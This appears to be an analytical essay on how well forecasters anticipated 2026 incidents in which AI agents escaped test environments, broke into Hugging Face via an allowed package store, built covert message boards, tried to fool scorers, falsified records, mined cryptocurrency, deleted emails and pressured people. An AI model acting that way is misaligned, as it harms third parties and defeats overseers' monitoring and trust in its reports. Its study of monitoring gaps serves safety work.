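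OpenAI's records contained even closer precedents. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 26 May agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face login tokens and used them to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's own site. The company found no connection with the July attack. Its later analysis also showed that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. A forecaster with access to these records could have seen the trend, but it may have been much harder to see in June, because OpenAI detected it with monitors it had improved using knowledge of the attack.

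The other notable case, in which an agent put pressure on an open-source maintainer, had a public precedent. In March, four months before AISI's test, Krueger's (2026) *Rogue AI is already here* described an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. It also mentioned an agent that secretly mined cryptocurrency and one that deleted its owner's emails despite repeated commands to stop. A reader could have expected more disputes between agents and maintainers, but it would have been much harder to predict that an agent would spend more than a day inventing people to win one.

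AISI says in its incident report that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had not thought that agents would use their internet access to target real people, or that safety-trained models needed an instruction to leave them alone. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This was a persistence forecast, which assumes that new models will behave like earlier ones, and the same kind of forecast failed at OpenAI.

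### What surprised the investigators

Ajeya Cotra, who had led METR's report with Hjalmar Wijk, was among the people best placed to guess what had happened at OpenAI. But after she, Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt investigated the attack, she published a list of five things she had been very wrong about, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* recounts.

Cotra's first mistake was to underestimate the scale, assuming that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several others. Cotra also thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might refer to something minor, such as agents occasionally seeing one another's files, but the agents had built several message boards. Third, Cotra believed, as Platformer's writer did, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, when most were looking for ways to fool the scorer.

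The remaining surprises were that the agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks for the group and that they tried to falsify records of what they had done. Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six agents that even briefly considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

These were mistakes about an event that had already happened and whose outline was public. Predicting the same details in May would have been harder. The five errors show that someone can be right about what agents can do while knowing little about how they will do it. But they do not show that METR's general picture was wrong, because Cotra was listing errors and had no reason to list correct guesses.

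The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that the same events, published as fiction, would have been "dismissed as too on the nose". Although that is easy to say afterwards about any strange event, it is relevant to scenario writing because authors such as those at the Centre for Future Generations discard futures that seem implausible, and they might well have discarded this one.

Cotra has since forecast that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a covert rogue deployment running inside an AI company. The date makes this forecast more useful than most warnings. But the best evidence for it would be a deployment that nobody had found, so people outside the companies could not easily show it to be wrong.

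### Response and harm

RAND's players had foreseen that people would struggle to work out who was responsible. Hugging Face could not name the source when it disclosed the break-in, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents had done it. OpenAI's own investigation identified the source. Such an investigation would not help if a developer kept quiet or if someone ran a downloaded model privately.

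The exercise was less informative about shutting agents down. Its players doubted that a government could switch off machines all over the world, but the July agents ran on one company's computers and that company could stop them. The difficulty was noticing that they needed to be stopped. IST's exercises had pointed to monitoring, and that general finding held up well. However, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and was running them on most of its internal coding work, but it had not turned them on for those tests. The finding therefore fits less well if it is read as a claim that the tools were inadequate. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that estimate may be generous because the company tuned its monitors after the attack.

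Governments' reactions were hard to forecast for another reason. In the June survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The experts had considered a very similar action, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the question was about releases and these models were already on the market.

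The events of 2026 did far less harm than anything in RAND's scenario, with no known deaths and no attack on power or water systems, so the exercise did not predict them.

On 6 August, IST rated the seriousness of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of 0 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had published the scale in February, so they could not have fitted it to the events. IST chose Level 2 because the agents had gone beyond test environments into real systems, and because the separate cases all showed the same indicator, acquiring resources without permission.

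Others could reasonably choose a different level. All the cases began in tests, which supports Level 1. But IST found that they shared a pattern, with some filters off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet. This supports Level 3, whose criterion is a consistent pattern across several incidents in real use. AISI's case also met part of the description of Level 4, because it showed three indicators at once. IST made its assessment before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, so it could not consider the falsified transcripts.

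### Whether general foresight was enough

A rough probability is enough to justify a cheap precaution. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if monitoring a test costs $20,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.4%. With these invented figures, forecasts of 2% and 40% would both justify monitoring. By this reasoning, the incidents that METR had collected and IST's finding about monitoring were already enough to act on, even though neither described what happened in July.

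The testers had foreseen the danger in general terms and still did not take the precautions. A general warning gave neither OpenAI nor AISI a reason to check the specific place where its protection was weak. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to an agent breaking out and hacking others. Bhardwaj said the company's engineers had worked hard to isolate each agent's virtual machine. However, the agents reached the internet through a package store that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. AISI had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations but not on its simulated networks.

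This reply gives more reason to doubt that warnings are enough than to stop making them. Foresight did lead OpenAI to pause one persistent model and monitor it more closely, but the company failed to take the same care with cybersecurity tests. It also shared information poorly between teams. The leaders who dealt with the package store's failure in July did not realise that agents were using a message board, although another team had seen signs of one in May. OpenAI has since told staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the run might have stopped 11 days before the July message board began.
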